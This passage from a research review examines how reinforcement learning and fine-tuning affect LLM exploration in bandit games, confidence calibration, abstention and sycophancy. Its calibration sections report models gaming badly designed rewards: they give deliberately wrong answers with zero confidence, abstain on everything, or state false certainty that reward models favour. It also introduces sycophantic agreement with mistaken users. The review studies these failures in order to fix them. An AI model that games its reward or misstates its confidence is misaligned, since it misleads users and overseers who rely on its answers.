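The discount makes this harder. Chen and colleagues multiply the value of future reward by 0.95 for each round of delay. If an exploratory pull lowers the immediate reward by 1 but raises every later payoff by 0.05, its discounted benefit is at most 0.95. The pull therefore counts as a small loss in training, although it would add 12.5 to later payoffs over another 250 rounds.

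A regret-based reward removes the noise. It scores the true mean of the chosen arm on a scale from the worst arm to the best:

reward = (μ_chosen − μ_worst) / (μ_best − μ_worst)

If the five arms have means of 1.0, 0.4, 0, −0.5 and −1.0, their rewards are 1, 0.7, 0.5, 0.25 and 0. The model's prompt still contains only noisy payoffs, but a lucky pull of a poor arm no longer gets a high reward in training. The delay remains, because testing a mediocre arm gets a low score in that round even if the information helps later. The designer must know the true means to compute this reward, which rules it out for most tasks outside a simulator.

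The UCB-matching reward is 1 if the model picks the arm UCB would pick given the same history, and 0 otherwise. This removes the noise and the delay, since each choice is immediately compared with UCB's. Chen and colleagues therefore set the discount between rounds to zero and judged each decision separately. Unlike SFT, this training uses situations the model reaches through its own choices, and it does not constrain how the model reasons.

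### Lower regret, and a small model that needed more help

All the trained 7B models improved. Chen and colleagues show regret in charts, but they also report average payoffs over the same 64 test games of 300 rounds, and each gain in average payoff per round lowers regret per round by the same amount. In the Gaussian games, the base model earned 0.79 per round. RL on raw payoffs and RL on the regret-based reward both raised this to 1.01, while SFT and UCB-matching RL reached 1.05, slightly above UCB's 1.04. Over 300 rounds, the first two methods therefore reduced regret by about 66 per game, and SFT and UCB-matching RL reduced it by about 78.

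The regret-based reward helped most early in a game. Over the first 50 rounds, the 7B model scored 0.84 per round when trained with it, compared with 0.81 when trained on raw payoffs. The two rewards performed more similarly in the Bernoulli games, which Chen and colleagues attribute to the lower noise in those games.

The 3B model depended much more on its teacher, UCB, than the 7B model did. During training with the regret-based reward, the 7B model chose the best arm more and more often in games with two, three and five arms, while the 3B model hardly improved. The 3B model did learn from UCB. In five-armed Gaussian games of 300 rounds, SFT raised how often it chose the best arm from 33% to 81%, and UCB-matching RL raised it from 33% to 71%.

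Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to the difficulty of long-horizon credit assignment. The 3B model's starting behaviour probably made this worse. It made greedy choices in 86% of the first 50 rounds but found the best arm in only 29%, so its games contained few successful searches for RL to reinforce. A UCB-matching reward can reinforce one good decision even in an otherwise bad game.

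The 3B model made some progress without a teacher. Over 300 rounds, RL on raw payoffs raised its share of best-arm choices to 49%, and the regret-based reward raised it to 57%. Chen and colleagues call the gains over the base model small, but the second is 24 percentage points. There is less sign of progress over the first 50 rounds, where the regret-based reward brought the share to only 39%.

### Longer games and different payoffs

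The models were trained on games of 50 rounds and tested on games of 300, and they kept improving after round 50. The 7B model trained to match UCB chose the best arm 71% of the time over the first 50 rounds and 86% over all 300. The SFT model began to make more calculation errors at round 51 but still chose the best arm 81% of the time overall. The prompt format probably helped, because a longer game changes the numbers in the table without making the prompt much longer. The trained models also handled games with ten arms, whereas the untrained 7B model settled on an inferior arm early.

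Changing the type of payoff caused more problems. Chen and colleagues conclude that RL transfers between Gaussian and Bernoulli games more reliably than SFT, but their detailed results support this mainly for UCB-matching RL. The models trained on raw payoffs or the regret-based reward had more variable worst-case results in the unfamiliar games. SFT transferred well in one direction. The model trained on Gaussian games still matched UCB's choices in every environment tested, because the UCB formula is the same for any payoffs.

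SFT failed in the other direction, from Bernoulli to Gaussian games. Bernoulli games pay only 0 or 1, so a model trained on them had never calculated a UCB value from a negative average. In Gaussian games it often added negative numbers incorrectly and then chose an arm that didn't match its own results. In one set of Gaussian games with widely spread payoffs, it failed to choose the arm to which it had given the highest value in 78% of decisions. This error rate rose to 89% when Chen and colleagues lowered the average payoff by 1, and fell to 44% when they raised it by 1. Raising the average makes negative numbers rarer but also produces more payoffs above 1, which were also absent from the model's training, so the fall in errors suggests that negative numbers were the main problem.

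Chen and colleagues interpret this as forgetting, in which narrow training damages the base model's ability to do arithmetic. The result resembles Gemma 2's knowing-doing gap, but here SFT on correct demonstrations seems to have caused the gap. Negative payoffs also affect models without this training. Austin and colleagues saw more exploration after such payoffs and suggest that it comes from expectations about the usual scale of rewards, which models learn from pre-training text.

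UCB-matching RL did better under the same change from Bernoulli to Gaussian games. But none of the methods prepared the models well for games in which the arms had similar average payoffs and individual payoffs were very noisy. The 7B models had learned to commit to an arm quickly, which hurt them when a few pulls revealed little. RL on raw payoffs did slightly better in these games.

### Abandoning the best arm

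Chen and colleagues count suffix failures, as Krishnamurthy and colleagues had done for GPT-4, to detect poor exploration that good averages can hide. A suffix failure at step 150 means that the player never chose the best arm in the second half of a 300-round game. *DORA Explorer* (2026), which proposes a way to improve exploration without training, also counts suffix failures from the halfway point.

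The results for the 7B models in Gaussian games are as follows.

| Player | Average payoff | Best-arm choices | Greedy choices | Suffix failures at step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.79 | 63.1% | 65.4% | 0% (0 of 64 games) |
| UCB | 1.04 | 80.6% | 95.4% | 4.7% (3) |
| RL, raw payoff | 1.01 | 79.8% | 91.7% | 4.7% (3) |
| RL, regret-based | 1.01 | 81.1% | 95.8% | 6.2% (4) |
| SFT | 1.05 | 81.3% | 95.5% | 6.2% (4) |
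| RL, UCB-matching | 1.05 | 85.7% | 97.0% | 9.4% (6) |
| Greedy rule | 1.01 | 71.7% | 98.3% | 25.0% (16) |

Every form of training increased suffix failures, but the methods differ by only a few games. UCB-matching RL failed in only three more games than UCB. If two players had the same true failure rate, a split at least as uneven as six failures to none would occur about 3% of the time by Fisher's exact test, and one at least as uneven as three to none about 24%. This is reasonable evidence that UCB-matching RL abandons the best arm more often than the base model does, but the counts are too close to rank the training methods.

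A low rate of suffix failures is a good sign only when the player also chooses the best arm often. The base model had no suffix failures, but in more than a third of rounds it chose an arm other than the current leader, so it kept returning to the best arm without ever settling on it. A player choosing arms at random would almost never have a suffix failure either, because its chance of missing the best of five arms for 150 rounds is practically zero, though its regret would be very high. The ε-greedy rule also had no failures in these games, although it chose the best arm only 68% of the time.

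The regret-based reward reduced the 3B model's suffix failures from 12.5% of games to 1.6%, or from eight games to one, but raised the 7B model's rate from zero to 6.2%. Before training, the 3B model made too many greedy choices in the early rounds and the 7B model made too few, so they had to change in opposite directions to improve the reward. UCB-matching RL raised the 3B model's failure rate to 17.2%, even though it made the model choose the best arm much more often.

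Suffix failures may reduce reward only slightly. The greedy rule failed in a quarter of its games but earned only 0.03 less per round than UCB. Over the first 50 rounds, both earned 0.91 per round. Abandoning the best arm loses little reward when the second-best arm is nearly as good, and closely matched arms are the hardest to tell apart. Rewards in games of the training length therefore did little to push the models toward UCB over the greedy rule.

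The greedy rule in this comparison evidently pulls every arm once before following the averages. Its choices are greedy 90% of the time over 50 rounds and 98.3% over 300, as five initial pulls would produce. Gemma 2 had the more basic fault of leaving many arms untried. A player that has tried every arm can still have a suffix failure if it gives up on the best one after a few unlucky payoffs.

### Greedy choices and two peaks

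The share of greedy choices is a steadier measure than suffix failures because it uses every round of every game. A high share is not a fault by itself, since UCB makes greedy choices 95.4% of the time. SFT and the regret-based reward raised the 7B model's share from the base model's 65.4% to almost the same level as UCB's, and much of that rise was an improvement.

The model trained with UCB-matching RL explored less than UCB, the algorithm it was trained to match. It made the greedy choice 97.0% of the time, which leaves about 9 non-greedy choices in a 300-round game, compared with about 14 for UCB. If each player spends five of those trying every arm once, the trained model later goes back to a trailing arm about four times and UCB about nine times. This difference is better evidence of reduced exploration than three extra suffix failures.

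Chen and colleagues also count how often each model chooses the best arm in each game. The base model's counts cluster around a middle value. After training they form two peaks, because the model picks the best arm in nearly every round of some games and in very few rounds of others. The greedy rule produces the same pattern.

Other models show two peaks even without this training. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), language models had to delegate work to one of two peers in each of 50 rounds, over 30 runs. They often chose the better peer either almost every time or almost never, whereas UCB mostly chose the better one. Two peaks are therefore a useful sign of early commitment, but they don't prove that training caused it. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the evidence that training was the cause comes from comparing the trained model with its own base model. The lower peak may still overstate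 the damage, since it includes games in which the second-best arm was almost as good.

### The formula the model learned

UCB-matching RL left the model to work out its own reasoning, and after training on Gaussian games it cited almost the same formula in 98% of its written explanations:

Q(a) + C·sqrt(log(N(a) + 1) / N(a))

The learned bonus replaces UCB's log t with log(N(a) + 1), so it doesn't grow while an arm is neglected and gives the model no added reason to return to it. With C = 0.5, UCB's bonus for an arm pulled once grows from 0.87 at step 20 to 1.19 at step 300, while the learned bonus stays at 0.42 until the model pulls that arm again.

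Suppose the best arm gives a reward of −0.2 on its first pull, by bad luck, while another arm has averaged 0.5 over many pulls. Three more arms have each been pulled once and done badly. UCB pulls the best arm again at around step 25, when the arm's bonus has grown enough to make up the difference. Under the learned formula, the best arm scores about 0.22, so it ranks below the arm that averaged 0.5 as long as that arm's average stays above 0.22.

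However, the growing bonus does not guarantee that UCB returns to the best arm quickly. If that arm's first pull is −1.5, UCB with C = 0.5 needs a bonus of at least 2 to try it again, which takes about 9 million rounds. UCB can therefore have suffix failures in a 300-round game, since its theoretical guarantee is about what happens eventually.

The formula describes the trained model's choices better than UCB does, but the model doesn't calculate it accurately. Chen and colleagues print one explanation in which the model sets C to 1 and gives bonuses of 0.693 and 0.549 to arms pulled once and twice. It left out the square roots, so the bonuses should have been 0.83 and 0.74. When the model departs from its own formula, it picks the greedy arm more than 86% of the time.

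On Bernoulli games, the model learned a simpler bonus, C/sqrt(N(a)), which also stays fixed while an arm goes unused. UCB demonstrations printed in the Gemma 2 study use a bonus of the same form, so they already contained this weakness. Chen and colleagues instead rewarded agreement with standard UCB, and their model still learned the weaker rule.

### How matching UCB became a reward for exploitation

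A reward for copying UCB mostly rewards exploitation, because UCB mostly exploits. Over the first 50 rounds, UCB makes about eight non-greedy choices, and the first five just try each arm once. A model that tried every arm once and then always chose the arm with the best average so far would therefore agree with UCB in roughly 93% of rounds, assuming similar histories. Learning exactly when to return to an arm with a lower average could add only about seven percentage points to its reward.

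The reward also gives equal weight to every round. A well-timed exploratory pull can improve all the rounds that follow, but it earns the same reward of 1 as a routine pull of the leading arm. Setting the discount factor to zero makes learning easier because training no longer has to connect decisions with later outcomes, but it also means that a decision gets no extra credit for large later benefits.

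Training on the model's own games should in principle limit the damage. If the model does not go back to an arm, UCB will eventually choose that arm, and the model will lose reward in every round until it does the same. With C = 0.5, however, UCB often does not go back within the 50 rounds of a training game, because its bonus cannot close the gap in that time if the arm's only payoff is more than about 0.84 below the leading average. The model can ignore such an arm without losing reward, so training does not teach it that UCB would go back to the arm in a longer game.

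Arithmetic errors add to the problem. Chen and colleagues found that the model's early explanations gave the correct UCB formula but often got the square roots and logarithms wrong. A wrong calculation can lead the model to choose the wrong arm and receive zero reward, and RL then makes both the formula and the error less likely. To pick the arm with the highest average, the model only has to read the table. Chen and colleagues attribute the change of formula partly to this failure of credit assignment, though the right formula with an unsuitable C could also have scored badly.

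SFT avoided most of this because it trained the model on each step of the calculation. In the kind of game it was trained on, the SFT model followed UCB more closely than the UCB-matching RL model did. The RL model's lower regret came partly from following UCB less closely in games that were too short for this to increase regret. Chen and colleagues suggest giving more weight to informative decisions during training, since routine exploitation greatly outnumbers them.

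### Training exploration on other tasks

Before this study, Tajwar, Jiang and colleagues tried to teach exploration through a wider range of tasks (*Training a Generally Curious Agent*, 2025). They used ten groups of tasks, including Wordle, Battleship, twenty questions and a bandit game. For most tasks, Llama 3.1 8B generated 20 attempts, with settings that encouraged variety. They first used SFT on the successful attempts, then combined SFT with direct preference optimisation, which raises the probability of a preferred attempt relative to a worse one without training a separate reward model.

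Training on all ten groups raised the average success rate by 47% relative to its original level. To test transfer, Tajwar and colleagues trained on nine groups and tested on the tenth. Success at finding the best bandit arm rose from 42.25% to 62.25% without any bandit training, but the gain on the code-breaking game Mastermind was minimal. In the bandit task, the model had 20 pulls to investigate the arms and was judged only on its final answer, so pulling a poor arm did not lower its score. The result shows that the model became better at gathering and using information, but not that it would balance exploration against payoffs in an ordinary bandit game. The method also relies on the base model sometimes succeeding, as Tajwar and colleagues acknowledge.

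More recent studies reward a model for its results over several attempts at the same task. This is a form of meta-reinforcement learning (meta-RL), in which a model trains on many tasks to learn how to adapt to new ones. Under this approach, a failed first attempt has some value if it provides information that leads to success later.

In *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-4B with up to three attempts per task. After each failure, the model wrote a reflection to guide its next attempt. They discounted the rewards from later attempts by a factor of 0.6 per attempt and compared this method, meta-RL, with ordinary RL on the same number of attempts. In Minesweeper, meta-RL succeeded 44.1% of the time on the first attempt, against 52.0% for the best ordinary RL method, but reached 74.4% against 55.1% within three attempts. On an online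 shopping task, meta-RL achieved 67.8% against 73.4% on the first attempt and 89.1% against 75.2% within three.

We would expect this pattern from a model that gives up some immediate success to gain information. Jiang and colleagues also found that meta-RL kept the model's attempts more varied than ordinary RL did, though less varied than the base model's. On two kinds of household task left out of training, the model succeeded 81.0% and 50.2% of the time with meta-RL, compared with 58.1% and 36.0% with ordinary RL. Meta-RL training took about twice as long because the attempts at a task must run one after another.

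Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL*, used test tasks that differed more from the training tasks. They trained Qwen3-8B on five games, including Wordle and Blackjack, and tested it on mazes and Mastermind. The reward was the number of successes over three attempts. By the third attempt, the model solved 55% of the mazes, compared with 45% after ordinary RL and 22% before training. Their training raised the success rate in Mastermind from 27% to 59%, while ordinary RL lowered it to 21%.

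Lin and colleagues also counted how many new places the model visited in a maze after a failed first attempt. The average was 1.64 for the base model, 4.11 after ordinary RL and 4.69 after meta-RL. Ordinary RL rewarded each attempt separately, yet it increased exploration about four-fifths as much as meta-RL did. Much of meta-RL's advantage may therefore have come from the model making better use of what it had already found.

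## Overconfidence: rewarding accurate statements of uncertainty

In a bandit game, the payoffs reward good play, even when the benefit of exploring comes late. Overconfidence is harder to correct with an ordinary outcome reward, because a reward for correct answers doesn't depend on how confident the model says it is. A model can therefore learn to earn a high reward and still be badly overconfident.

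### Measuring calibration

A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that 70% of the answers it gives with a confidence of 0.7 are correct. The usual measure of the mismatch is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort the answers into bins by stated confidence, often ten of them, and compute

ECE = Σ over bins of (share of answers in the bin) × |accuracy in the bin − average confidence in the bin|

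Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It states a confidence of 0.9 for 60 of them and gets 36 right, and it states 0.5 for the other 40 and gets 16 right. Its accuracy is 60% in the first bin and 40% in the second, so its ECE is 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.22. The model is overconfident in both bins, but underconfidence by the same amounts would give the same ECE.

A low ECE does not mean that the stated confidence is useful. If this model always stated a confidence equal to its overall accuracy, 0.52, its ECE would be zero, but a user could not tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Researchers therefore also report AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. AUROC is about 0.60 for the original model and 0.5 for the one that always states 0.52. The Brier score, the average squared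 difference between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), depends both on how closely confidence matches accuracy and on how well it separates right answers from wrong ones.

### Why rewarding correctness favours guessing

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point and anything else, including "I don't know", earns 0. A guess with probability p of being right then earns p on average, while abstaining earns 0. Even a random guess at someone's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that abstaining is never the best response under such grading, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates.

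This reward also ignores false confidence. A wrong answer earns zero whether the model states a confidence of 0.1 or 1.0.

Kalai and colleagues apply the argument to the benchmarks that developers use to compare models. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined mark answers as either right or wrong and give no credit for admitting ignorance. The tenth gives partial credit at most. A model that always guesses will therefore outscore an otherwise identical model that says when it doesn't know.

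The paper argues from incentives and does not measure how much overconfidence comes from grading. It reprints OpenAI's calibration plots for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which show that the model's probabilities were well calibrated before RL and less so afterwards. The plots do not show which part of the training was responsible.

They propose stating a confidence target t in each question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A correct answer earns one point, so a model with probability p of being right earns p − (1 − p)·t/(1 − t) points on average by answering, which is positive only when p is greater than t. With a target of 0.9, a wrong answer loses nine points, so answering raises the expected score only if the model is more than 90% likely to be right.

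### Deriving a reward for accurate confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, ask the model for a confidence q along with its answer and subtract the squared error of q from the reward for correctness:

reward = c − (q − c)², where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one

A correct answer therefore earns 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong one earns −q². If the answer is right with probability p, the expected reward is

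p·(1 − (1 − q)²) − (1 − p)·q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)²

The last form shows both incentives. Misstating the confidence lowers the expected reward by (q − p)², so the best choice is q = p. The expected reward is then p², which is higher for answers that are more likely to be right.

If an answer has a 30% chance of being right, a model that states a confidence of 0.9 earns 0.09 − 0.36 = −0.27 on average, while one that states 0.3 earns 0.09. If the model can find another answer with a 60% chance of being right, and states a confidence of 0.6, it earns 0.36 on average.

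This reward is closely related to Kalai's confidence targets. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* that averaging the scores from many such targets gives a reward for stated confidence. If each target t is drawn with probability proportional to 1 − t, so that low targets are more common, and the model answers whenever its stated confidence q exceeds t, the average score is 1 − (1 − q)² for a correct answer and −q² for a wrong one.

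### Rewards that favour deliberate mistakes

The correctness term is essential. With the squared error alone, a model that accurately states its probability p of being correct receives an average reward of −p(1 − p), which is highest when the answer is certain to be right or certain to be wrong. The easiest way to get the maximum reward is to give a nonsense answer and state a confidence of zero. When Damani and colleagues trained a model on the squared error alone, its accuracy fell to zero and its calibration became perfect.

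The correctness term must also be large enough relative to the squared error. If we multiply the squared error by 2, an honest answer earns p(2p − 1) on average, which is negative whenever p is below one half. A deliberate mistake with zero confidence earns 0, so the model is better off making one whenever its honest answer would probably be wrong. Tan and colleagues show that the reward is safe only if the weight on the squared error is at most 1, which is the value Damani and colleagues use. Even at that weight, the incentive to try a hard question is weak. An answer with a 5% chance of being right earns 0.0025 on average, compared with 0.05 under the plain correctness reward.

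A logarithmic score, which gives log q for a correct answer and log(1 − q) for a wrong one, also makes it best for the model to state a confidence q equal to p, its probability of being correct. However, even with 1 added for correctness, this score can favor deliberately wrong answers. A deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of zero earns 0, while an honest answer with a 30% chance of being right earns about −0.31 on average. The model needs to be about 65% sure before an honest attempt earns more than a deliberate mistake.

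Damani and colleagues tested this on a toy task in which a model predicted the next draw from five options and could also give an invalid answer. With the logarithmic reward, the model almost always gave the invalid answer, whereas with the squared error it was right 34.4% of the time and had an ECE of 0.02. The logarithmic reward did not cause this problem on a real question-answering task. In later experiments on question answering and mathematics, Tan and colleagues found that models trained with unsafe rewards can learn to give up on some questions.

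They also designed safe rewards that penalise overconfidence and underconfidence unequally. The best choice in theory is still q = p, but training never reaches it exactly. The trained models tended to err in the direction with the smaller penalty, so a calibration reward can replace overconfidence with underconfidence.

### Results for the combined reward

The main experiments in *Beyond Binary Rewards* start from the pre-trained version of Qwen2.5-7B and use GRPO with 32 responses per question and no KL penalty. One model trained on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. The researchers removed one or both paragraphs from two-thirds of the training questions so the model would often have reason to be unsure. Another model trained on 15,000 mathematics problems. The models wrote their reasoning, an answer, an analysis of their uncertainty and a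 confidence between 0 and 1.

Damani and colleagues compared this method with RL on correctness alone. They also used supervised learning to train separate classifiers on the correctness-only model's successes and failures, to predict whether its answers were right. Two were full copies of Qwen2.5-7B trained with different losses, and another was a linear probe, a much smaller classifier that reads the model's internal activations.

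Each cell gives accuracy, then ECE. The columns for new tasks give averages over six datasets after training on HotpotQA and over five after training on mathematics.

| Method | HotpotQA | New tasks (HotpotQA training) | Mathematics | New tasks (mathematics training) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7%, 0.53 | 53.3%, 0.40 | 56.1%, 0.39 | 47.8%, 0.45 |
| RL on correctness | 63.0%, 0.37 | 53.9%, 0.46 | 72.9%, 0.26 | 52.5%, 0.49 |
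| Same, with cross-entropy classifier | 63.0%, 0.07 | 53.9%, 0.24 | 72.9%, 0.10 | 52.5%, 0.33 |
| Same, with squared-error classifier | 63.0%, 0.09 | 53.9%, 0.33 | 72.9%, 0.10 | 52.5%, 0.27 |
| Same, with linear probe | 63.0%, 0.10 | 53.9%, 0.38 | 72.9%, 0.13 | 52.5%, 0.30 |
| RL on correctness and confidence | 62.1%, 0.03 | 56.2%, 0.21 | 72.7%, 0.10 | 50.9%, 0.25 |
| SFT, then RL on both | not run | not run | 72.2%, 0.08 | 43.8%, 0.18 |

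After RL on correctness alone, the model got 37% of its HotpotQA answers wrong. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was also 0.37, because it claimed near-total certainty almost every time. Its confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones no better than chance (AUROC 0.50). Its ECE was lower than the base model's only because its accuracy had risen. On new tasks, where accuracy barely changed, ECE rose from 0.40 to 0.46.

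This baseline was at a disadvantage because the researchers never asked it for a confidence during training, and obtained one at test time by adding a sentence to the end of its response. Asking it to analyse its uncertainty first, as the other model did, lowered its ECE on HotpotQA only to 0.34. The model trained with the combined reward still had an ECE of 0.09 when told to skip the analysis, so the reward improved calibration much more than the prompt did.

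The classifiers are stronger baselines. On mathematics, both full-size classifiers matched the combined reward's ECE and were better at separating right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.78 against 0.67. The combined reward did better on average on new tasks, and it doesn't require training and running a second model, as a full-size classifier does.

Some individual tasks had much larger errors than the averages. After HotpotQA training, the ECE was 0.06 on TriviaQA, where the model was right 61% of the time. On SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions, the ECE was 0.34 and accuracy was 12%, so the model was still overconfident. The squared-error classifier had an ECE of 0.06 on SimpleQA. On CommonsenseQA, the combined reward gave an ECE of 0.30 with 91% accuracy. This can only come from underconfidence, because at that accuracy the model's average confidence can be at most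 9 points too high.

The stated confidence evidently changed too little from easy tasks to hard ones. A model that had the same accuracies but stated a confidence of 0.6 for every answer would have an average ECE of 0.23 on the six new tasks, only slightly worse than the trained model's 0.21. The average AUROC of 0.68 is better evidence that something useful carried over, since a constant confidence would score 0.5.

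The combined reward also gave two other models a lower ECE on HotpotQA than RL on correctness did. The improvement was larger for OLMo 2 7B (0.09 versus 0.38) than for Qwen3-8B (0.23 versus 0.36).

### Training only the confidence

*Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) prevents deliberate mistakes in another way. The model first writes its answer, which then stays fixed, and RL trains only the tokens that state its confidence on a scale from 0 to 10. Because the model cannot improve its score by changing the answer, the logarithmic reward does not encourage wrong answers, even without a correctness term. The method is not designed to make the model more accurate.

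On TriviaQA, RL reduced the ECE of Llama 3 8B from 0.35 to 0.02 and raised its AUROC from 0.59 to 0.86, while accuracy stayed at 63%. A probe trained by supervised learning had a slightly lower ECE (0.019 against 0.023) but also a lower AUROC (0.82). The probe had the lower ECE on all four other models tested, sometimes by a wide margin. For Qwen 2.5 3B, RL reduced ECE from 0.53 to 0.15, while the probe reached 0.02. RL had the higher AUROC on three of those four models.

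The probe did worse when the questions changed. On medical exam questions, its ECE was 0.21, compared with 0.11 for RL and 0.45 for the untrained Llama model. On CommonsenseQA, the probe's ECE was 0.48, while RL left the model's ECE almost unchanged, at 0.29 compared with 0.28 before training.

Damani and colleagues tried a similar method, starting with a model already trained with RL on correctness and training only its analysis and confidence. Its ECE was 0.08 on HotpotQA and 0.25 on new tasks, slightly worse than when everything was trained together. They suggest that the earlier RL may have left the model's responses with too little variety. Both studies used models with at most 9 billion parameters, so they don't show how well the methods work on much larger ones. *RL-ARC* (2026) extends the combined reward to confidence that the model states during its reasoning as well as at the end.

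### What SFT can do

The confidence stated in an SFT demonstration has to fit the model being trained, so it must come from that model's own success rate. If the model answers a question 20 times and gets it right 6 times, the demonstration should state a confidence of 0.3.

Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans fine-tuned GPT-3 on labels of this kind in 2022, as Damani and colleagues recount. Bani-Harouni and colleagues describe several other sources of labels, including probes, token probabilities and agreement among repeated answers. Agreement can be measured without knowing the correct answer, but it fails on systematic errors. A model that gives the same wrong answer 20 times would get a perfect agreement score, so SFT on that label would train it to express certainty in that answer.

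Bani-Harouni and colleagues object that SFT can be no better than its labels and that copying a calibrated score does not guarantee calibrated output. The labels are also noisy, since an estimate from 20 samples is typically off by about 0.1 when the true success rate is 0.3. If later training makes the model more accurate, the labels go out of date, whereas RL scores each new answer as the model produces it. Damani and colleagues suggest that this constant adjustment may help calibration learned through RL generalise.

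These are reasons to expect RL to do better, but neither study compares it with a model fine-tuned to state its own success rate. Both do compare it with supervised classifiers and probes, which do well on familiar tasks. This makes sense because the cross-entropy loss of a classifier trained on right and wrong answers is a logarithmic score, so it also favours the true probability. Both kinds of training need a record of when the model was right.

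SFT can help a model reason about its confidence. The final row of the table shows a model that was first fine-tuned on 500 examples in which DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, analysed the uncertainty in Qwen's own solutions. The researchers left confidence scores out of these examples so that the model would learn them through RL. ECE improved on both mathematics and new tasks, but accuracy on new tasks fell to 43.8%. The model often found the right answer in its reasoning and then wrote an unrelated number in the answer field. Adding a one-line warning to the prompt brought accuracy back up to 49.8%, so most of the loss came from formatting errors.

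Grading mistakes affect both methods. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) warns that a correct answer may fail an exact-match test because the list of accepted answers is incomplete. In one HotpotQA example, the model described an actor as French with a confidence of 0.4, which exact matching counts as wrong because the reference answer was "Lithuanian-born French". Training on such labels teaches the model to predict whether its wording will match the reference, which may make it underconfident about the facts.

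### Paying for abstention

In many applications a model must decide whether to answer, and a reward can target that decision directly. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for a wrong answer. Abstaining has the higher expected reward when the chance of being right is below λ/(1 + λ). The penalty λ is Kalai's penalty in another notation. With λ = 1 the threshold is 50%, and with λ = 100, which the paper suggests for medical diagnosis, it is 99%. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) changes the reward for abstaining instead, and reports that this controls the trade-off between accuracy and false answers across several models and datasets.

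Training can fail even with the correct threshold. *KARL* (2026) finds that fixed rewards of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer can make a model abstain on everything. The way GRPO calculates advantages helps to explain why. Suppose that early in training a model gets a hard question wrong seven times out of eight and abstains once. Abstaining then has an advantage of +2.65, the same as a single correct answer among seven wrong ones. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, a smaller reward for abstaining would give the same advantage as long as it exceeded the reward for a wrong answer. Once the model abstains every time, all the rewards are equal and it stops learning from that question, even if it could have learned to solve it.

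*TIAR* (2026) varies the reward for abstaining with the model's success rate on each question, from 1 when every attempt fails to 0 when half succeed and −1 when all succeed. An attempt earns −1, 0 and 1 on average at those success rates, so the model should switch from abstaining to answering at 50%. The change strengthens the incentive on either side of this threshold but doesn't move it, although the paper presents it as an improvement on a fixed threshold of 50%.

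An abstention reward also gives a model less information than a reward for stated confidence. It teaches the model only whether its chance of being correct is above one threshold, so the model answers whether that chance is 55% or 95%. Damani and colleagues trained a model with a reward of 0.5 for abstaining, then told it not to abstain and asked for its confidence. Its ECE on HotpotQA was 0.31, much worse than the 0.03 from the combined reward. The abstention reward was not meant to teach a model to state its confidence, but the test shows that learning when to abstain did not make the stated confidence accurate.

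### Reward models that prefer confident answers

All these rewards depend on a program, or another model, that can check the answer. If developers instead use a reward model trained on preferences, its scores may favour overconfidence. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested this by making two copies of each existing response and adding a random confidence score to the end of each copy, from 7 to 10 on one and from 0 to 3 on the other. The reward models consistently gave the copy with the higher number a better score, whether people had preferred or rejected the response.

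The same study compared two models with their versions from before preference training. On CommonsenseQA, the earlier versions used a wide range of confidence scores, while the later ones mostly used high scores. The reward models' bias could explain this change, but the comparison does not prove that it did. Preference data rarely contains numerical confidence scores, so the reward models were evaluating an unfamiliar kind of text, and their bias may not apply equally to ordinary phrases such as "I think".

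Leng and colleagues proposed two repairs. One trains the reward model further, so that it prefers high confidence on responses that people chose and low confidence on those they rejected. The other leaves the reward model alone and changes its score during RL:

reward = r + 2·(r − average)·(s − 0.5)

Here r is the reward model's score for the answer without its confidence statement, the average is a running average of these scores, and s is the stated confidence. Both methods lowered ECE compared with ordinary preference training. For Llama 3 8B on school mathematics problems, retraining the reward model lowered ECE by 6.44 percentage points.

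Neither repair changed calibration much in a later test by Bani-Harouni and colleagues. On TriviaQA, they measured an ECE of 0.33 for the retrained reward model and 0.36 for the adjusted score, compared with 0.35 for the untrained Llama model. Their own method reached 0.02, though it had the advantage of training on TriviaQA questions with known answers.

The formula for the adjusted score suggests one reason for the poor result. The reward is linear in the stated confidence s, so the best confidence is 1 when an answer's expected score is above average and 0 when it is below. If the possible gains and losses are the same size, a model that is 60% sure of an answer maximizes its expected reward by stating complete certainty. The squared error avoids this because its expected penalty grows faster as the stated confidence moves away from the true probability. The adjusted score also depends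 on how highly the reward model rates an answer, which may differ from whether the answer is true.

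## Agreement with mistaken users: a bias that reward training can cause or reduce

Besides confidence, reward models can favour agreement with the user. People often like to hear that they are right, and a reward model trained on their choices learns this preference too. Users are often right, so agreement is not a fault in itself. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, therefore define sycophancy as inappropriate agreement, that is, endorsing a claim that calls for correction or qualification.

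### Measuring sycophancy

Researchers usually put pressure on a model by adding a mistaken opinion to a question or by objecting to the model's correct answer. In an answer-flip test, they ask each question twice, once alone and once with a user's opinion, and count the share of questions on which the answer changes. For example, a model flips if it answers "no" when asked whether Sydney is the capital of Australia, but "yes" when the user adds "I'm fairly sure it is".

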